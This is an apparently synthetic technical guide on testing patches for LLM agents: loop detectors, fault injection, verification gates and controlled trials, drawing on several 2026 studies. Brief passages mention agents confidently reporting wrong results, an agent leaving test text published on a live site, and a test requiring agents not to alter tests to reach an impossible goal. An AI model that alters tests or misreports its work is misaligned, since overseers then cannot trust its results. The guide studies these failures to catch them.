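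Reviewers should not know the detector's result, or they may defer to it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a blind audit of a repetition detector that flags an output when a passage of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end. On 81 outputs, 87.8% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 81.8% of the loops that people found. The researchers used prompts meant to trigger loops, so these figures don't show how reliable its alarms would be in ordinary use.

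A script can label exact repeats, for example with the rule Chen and colleagues used to count loops. In one of their runs, the agent had to find servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It searched three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time, and the rule labels the last two searches as repeats. The rule would also label repeated checks of a slow build, so a person still has to decide which repeats were useless.

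Another easy way to label alarms is by the outcome of the run, counting an alarm as false if the agent later succeeded. How well this works depends on the agent. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a fast and cheap model that picks each action from a list without writing out any reasoning. In MapReader, a text game about navigation and fetching objects, Jev solved only 3 of the 64 tasks in which it took the same action at least three times in the same situation, but all 36 of the others. In another study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half of the tasks in which it repeated a call. The two studies measured repetition differently, but a developer should still replay runs of the agent that the detector will monitor.

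Recordings can also help set a detector's threshold. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent on 361 desktop tasks, of which it solved 290. Their detector adds up several warning signs, such as heavy token use, unusual changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" in the model's reasoning. They chose each threshold using only the successful runs, so that they could be 95% confident that the share of successful runs setting off an alarm would stay below a set limit.

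| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs detected | Median steps between alarm and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

To check the method, Kumar and colleagues split the successful runs at random 200 times and tested each threshold on runs they had not used to choose it. The false-alarm rate exceeded its limit in 2.0% to 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the method allows. The method does not limit missed failures. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, the detector caught none of the failures in media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly with a wrong result.

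### How many runs are enough

Just as 300 runs without a loop leave room for a true rate of about 1%, so do 300 replayed runs without a false stop. The figure comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately q = 3/n.

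If a patch causes no false stops in 300 healthy runs, the 95% upper bound on its false-stop rate is about 1%. One false stop raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. A patch could therefore pass this test without a false stop and still stop about 100 healthy runs a day in a service that has 10,000 of them.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future work. Thirty recordings of each of ten tasks are not 300 independent runs. The bound is also looser for rare kinds of work. If batch edits make up 2% of all runs, a sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even with no false stops among those six, the upper bound on the false-stop rate for batch edits is 39%. False stops tend to cluster in a few kinds of task, so a developer should collect extra recordings of batch edits, slow builds and other legitimate repetition.

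### What a recording can't show

A recording shows when a patch would intervene. Everything after that point comes from an agent that never received the intervention.

Forced stops are an exception because a stopped run has no continuation. With a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, stopping every flagged run would have cut Kumar and colleagues' success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. The stops would have ended 29 of the 290 successful runs, or 8% of all tasks, and saved 28.3% of the output tokens.

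To test a warning or a retry, the developer has to run the agent again. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. On recordings, the model rated an example from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. The researchers then let the model intervene in live runs, either by undoing the agent's last action so the agent could try again or by adding a warning.

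On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without interventions and 35% to 39% with them. GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and would have finished. A rollback often made it abandon that answer and start searching, which triggered more interventions.

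Predicting failures more accurately would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would gain 4 to 8 points. The same patch can help one model and badly damage another, and replaying recorded runs does not reveal this.

### Silent operation

After a replay, the developer can connect the detector to the live agent and have it log alarms without acting on them. This tests the detector on the current model and tasks, and it exposes mistakes in how the detector is connected, such as altimate-code's counter, which reset with every message. Gemini CLI's threshold change came without false alarm rates from before and after, which this logging would have supplied.

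The logging must not change what the agent does, so the detector must not add anything to the model's context or delay its calls. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) show how to check this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Before using their test software to disturb an agent's tool calls, they ran the agent with the software passing every message through unchanged and found no significant difference from runs without it.

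Running a patch silently, like replay, can't show how the agent would respond to an intervention, because the agent never receives one. Real loops also continue at the user's expense until a spending limit or another rule ends them.

### Forcing the conditions that create traps

Months may pass before a build server hangs while a user is away, but a developer can create such conditions on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. The traps described so far suggest four tests.

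| Condition | How to create it | Result to require |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tool | A fake build server that returns "running" for five minutes, fifteen minutes or forever | The agent waits out the first two and stops with a report in the third |
| Cut-off output | A reply limit that interrupts a large file | The model learns why the output ended, and the harness doesn't record success |
| Absent user | A run without a terminal, in which the harness asks a question | The wait ends at its time limit and the run continues or stops as planned |
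| Unreachable goal | A test database that is switched off | The agent reports the obstacle and leaves the tests unchanged |

Several recent studies inject faults into agents' tools. Iannillo and colleagues ran 1,350 trials, with 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks, three conditions and three repetitions. They took the mix of faults from 57,240 discussions in 1,774 public code repositories. The faulty tools returned an error, gave a wrong or badly formatted answer, paused for 30 seconds or never answered.

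In the runs with planned faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs in every combination of framework and model, so a developer who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model handled the faults no better than its 20-billion-parameter one. One run scored well because the agent ignored its tools and converted every unit from memory. No fault occurred in 12% of the runs where one was planned, and excluding those runs raises the drop in score from 60% to 67%, so developers have to check that each planned fault occurred.

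How long a fault lasts matters as much as its type. In this study, 91% of the fault mix was permanent, and only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were brief or intermittent. A retry rule would look useless there because retrying can't fix a permanent fault. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a test of recovery from temporary errors, in which 30% of the faults are timeouts, 20% are rate limits and 5% are incomplete responses. The same rule could look excellent on that test. A developer should test the rule under both kinds of fault and report the results separately.

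*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fault rate of 0 to 50% to each step that uses a tool. At 10%, a task with ten such steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault, so long tasks look fragile partly because they have more steps where a fault can occur. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests timeouts, rate limits and partial responses separately as well as together, which makes it easier to tell which fault a patch handles badly.

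*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines fault injection with replay. It records a run with working tools, then reruns the agent with one of the recorded tool responses changed. The agent receives recorded responses until it does something different from the original run, after which its calls go to the real tools. This removes the main weakness of replay, but calls to the real tools can have real effects, so the agent needs a test environment. A developer can test a patch against exactly the same fault. Without such patches, the best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result.

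The fault lists in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* do not include absent users, and Iannillo and colleagues left out both people and cut-off outputs, so a developer has to write those tests. There is more existing work on unreachable goals. *CURA* included 27 impossible desktop tasks and let the agent inspect the computer, without changing anything, before it began. The agent correctly refused 20 of the impossible tasks and did not refuse any feasible ones.

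### Seventeen ways to make an agent check its work

A controlled trial runs the same tasks with and without a patch and compares the outcomes. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest trial so far, which compares 17 ways of getting an agent to check its work. The trial tested seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, with three attempts per task. Without any of the 17 designs, the agents solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks on average.

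The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points, and the cost relative to an unmodified run.

| Type of check | Designs | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Relative cost, Terminal-Bench / SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 / 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 / 0.85–0.89 |
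| Completion gates | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 / 1.48–1.56 for gates that reject the work |
| Review by a separate model | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 / 1.00–1.04 |

Results varied widely between the models behind the averages. On Terminal-Bench, a gate that prompted the agent to run its work before finishing raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score by 8.3 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Some of this difference is chance, because with about 90 attempts per model, a single attempt moves the score by about one point, and two identical harnesses could easily differ by several. The averages over seven models are more reliable, but a gain of one or two points is still weak evidence.

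When the agent first tried to stop, the gate in this trial sent it one message, then accepted its next attempt without ever checking its work. Some messages were requests to inspect or run the work. Others were reports that an automated check had found the task incomplete, even if the work was correct. When such a report came as a simulated user message, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps, and they changed files in 86–96% of those runs.

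More work sometimes helped. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in lines that also contain an internet address. After a rejection, it found that its pattern missed dates that came before the address, and fixed the pattern. In another task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had set up a server for two versions of a website. But after a gate's instruction to test the setup as a user would, it published test text to both versions, left the text there and failed. In a run without the gate, it restored the correct content and passed.

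Zhang and colleagues recommend against asking an agent to recheck its own work at the end, because the gains are too small to justify the extra step. Their trial didn't include a gate that runs real tests, so the result isn't evidence against using one. The trial also can't show how often agents get trapped by a gate that blocks repeatedly, because every gate in it let the agent finish on the second attempt.

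In the review designs, a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, started with a fresh context. It received the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the designs it also received the record of the agent's work. It was allowed to run checks but not to change the work. If the reviewer found a fault, the agent received the findings and had one chance to fix it. On the date task, the reviewer tried a line with the date before the address, and the agent corrected its pattern.

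Extra reviews brought smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, average accuracy rose from 62.7% with one reviewer to 65.8% with four, at 1.33 times the total cost. A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. Review can also come too late. In one run, the reviewer correctly found that a program didn't clean up after a cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

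### Trials of rules that break loops

The evidence on loop detectors is weaker. Trivedy's benchmark gain followed several changes to the harness, including a loop detector. Trivedy also reports that the agent scored 53.9% when it used the model's highest reasoning setting throughout, because it ran out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down. A setting unrelated to loops therefore changed the score by almost ten points. The team also revised the harness after reading failures on the same benchmark that it used to measure the improvement. The team works for LangChain, which sells software for recording and analysing agent runs. The detector may have helped, but measuring its effect would require a run with the detector off and everything else unchanged.

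Yu and colleagues tested a loop-breaking rule on its own. When Jev was about to take an action for the third time in the same situation, their simplest rule replaced it with Jev's next choice. A second rule handed control to a larger language model for up to two steps. They tested both rules on 100 cooking games in which a wrong action can permanently destroy an ingredient.

| Rule | Games won | Lost through an irreversible action | Out of steps |
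|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3 | 43 |
| Jev's next choice | 66 | 13 | 21 |
| Two steps by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83 | 11 | 2 |

With the simple rule, agents won 12 more games but also had ten more irreversible losses, because agents that used to repeat a harmless action until the end now tried something else. The game scores getting stuck and losing irreversibly the same way, but getting stuck may be safer for an agent that can delete files or send payments.

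Ranking the rules by loop count alone would also have put them in the wrong order. In MapReader, the simple rule cut excess repetitions from 5,462 to 42 but solved 62% of the tasks. The rule with the larger model left 282 excess repetitions and solved 97%.

A trial should also include random interventions, to show whether the detector's timing matters. Yu and colleagues called a larger model, GLM-5.3, at random moments about as often as their detector did. The agent solved 74% of MapReader tasks with the random calls and 99% with the detector's. The detector's interventions could last two steps and the random ones only one, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Vasudev and colleagues found almost no benefit from timing. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% without interventions, 51% with those of the trained predictor and 49% with equally frequent random ones. The results probably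 differ because a larger model can supply a better action, while a warning or rollback gives the agent no new action to try.

### How an average can hide a trap

A patch that frees 6 stuck runs in 100 but causes 4 others to get stuck has the same net gain as a patch that frees 2 and causes none to get stuck. If those 4 runs all involve slow builds, the first patch has created a new way to get stuck for everyone with slow builds, which the average doesn't show.

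Vasudev and colleagues separate the two effects. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the patch, r the share of those failures that the patch rescues, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

Suppose 40 of the 100 runs failed without the patch. The patch fixed 6 of those 40, so r is 15%, and broke 4 of the other 60, so d is about 6.7%. At these rates, the patch helps only if more than about 31% of tasks would fail without it. If a better model fails only 20% of tasks without the patch, and r and d stay the same, the patch lowers its success rate by 2.3 percentage points.

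Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these numbers in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their pilot on ALFWorld, r was 12% and d was 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so they predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%. But the pilot had so few successes that the estimate of d depends on about five tasks.

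Chance also produces rescued and stranded runs. An agent that solves a task half the time will often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, even without a patch. To measure this effect, the developer should run the unpatched agent twice and count how many results change. If five of 100 tasks improve and five get worse between the two identical runs, then six rescued runs and four stranded ones with the patch are not evidence that it helps. Reliably detecting a two-point gain like this would take roughly 2,000 tasks, each run with and without the patch.

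Confirming a suspected trap takes far fewer runs. The developer can read the four stuck runs, see that they all involve slow builds, and repeat those four tasks ten times each with and without the patch. If the patched agent fails every time and the unpatched agent usually succeeds, the patch is clearly the cause.

### A test protocol

The steps below are ordered by the resources they require, from least to most. The numerical limits are examples, and a developer can accept more false alarms from a patch that only adds a warning than from one that ends the run.

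| Step | What to measure | Condition for continuing | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay at least 300 healthy runs and a set of known loops | False stops and missed loops for each kind of task | No false stops | Kumar and colleagues' false-alarm limits mostly held on unused recordings |
| Operate silently on live work | Alarms for each kind of task | No kind of task repeatedly sets off false alarms | No trial; the case rests on reasoning |
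| Force the four conditions | Whether each run ends, and with what status | Every run ends within its limit and reports its status correctly | Iannillo and colleagues exposed hidden failures with forced faults but didn't test patches |
| Run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the patch | p, r and d | p is well above d/(r + d) | Vasudev and colleagues correctly predicted one gain |
| Run a controlled trial on new tasks | Rescued and stranded runs, irreversible losses and cost | The gain exceeds the difference between two unpatched runs, and no group of tasks is stranded | Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found effects that replay could not have shown |
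| Release to a small share of users | The same measures, plus complaints | No new kind of false stop | No trial; the case rests on reasoning |

The developer should choose the number of runs before the trial begins. Someone who looks at the results every day and stops as soon as the patch is ahead will approve many useless patches. If a patched run causes irreversible damage or passes every limit without ending, however, the trial should pause until the developer has found the cause.

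When the model changes, a patch needs at least a new replay and a new pilot. Kumar and colleagues kept their alarm threshold but gave the agent a stronger planning model, and the false-alarm rate tripled.
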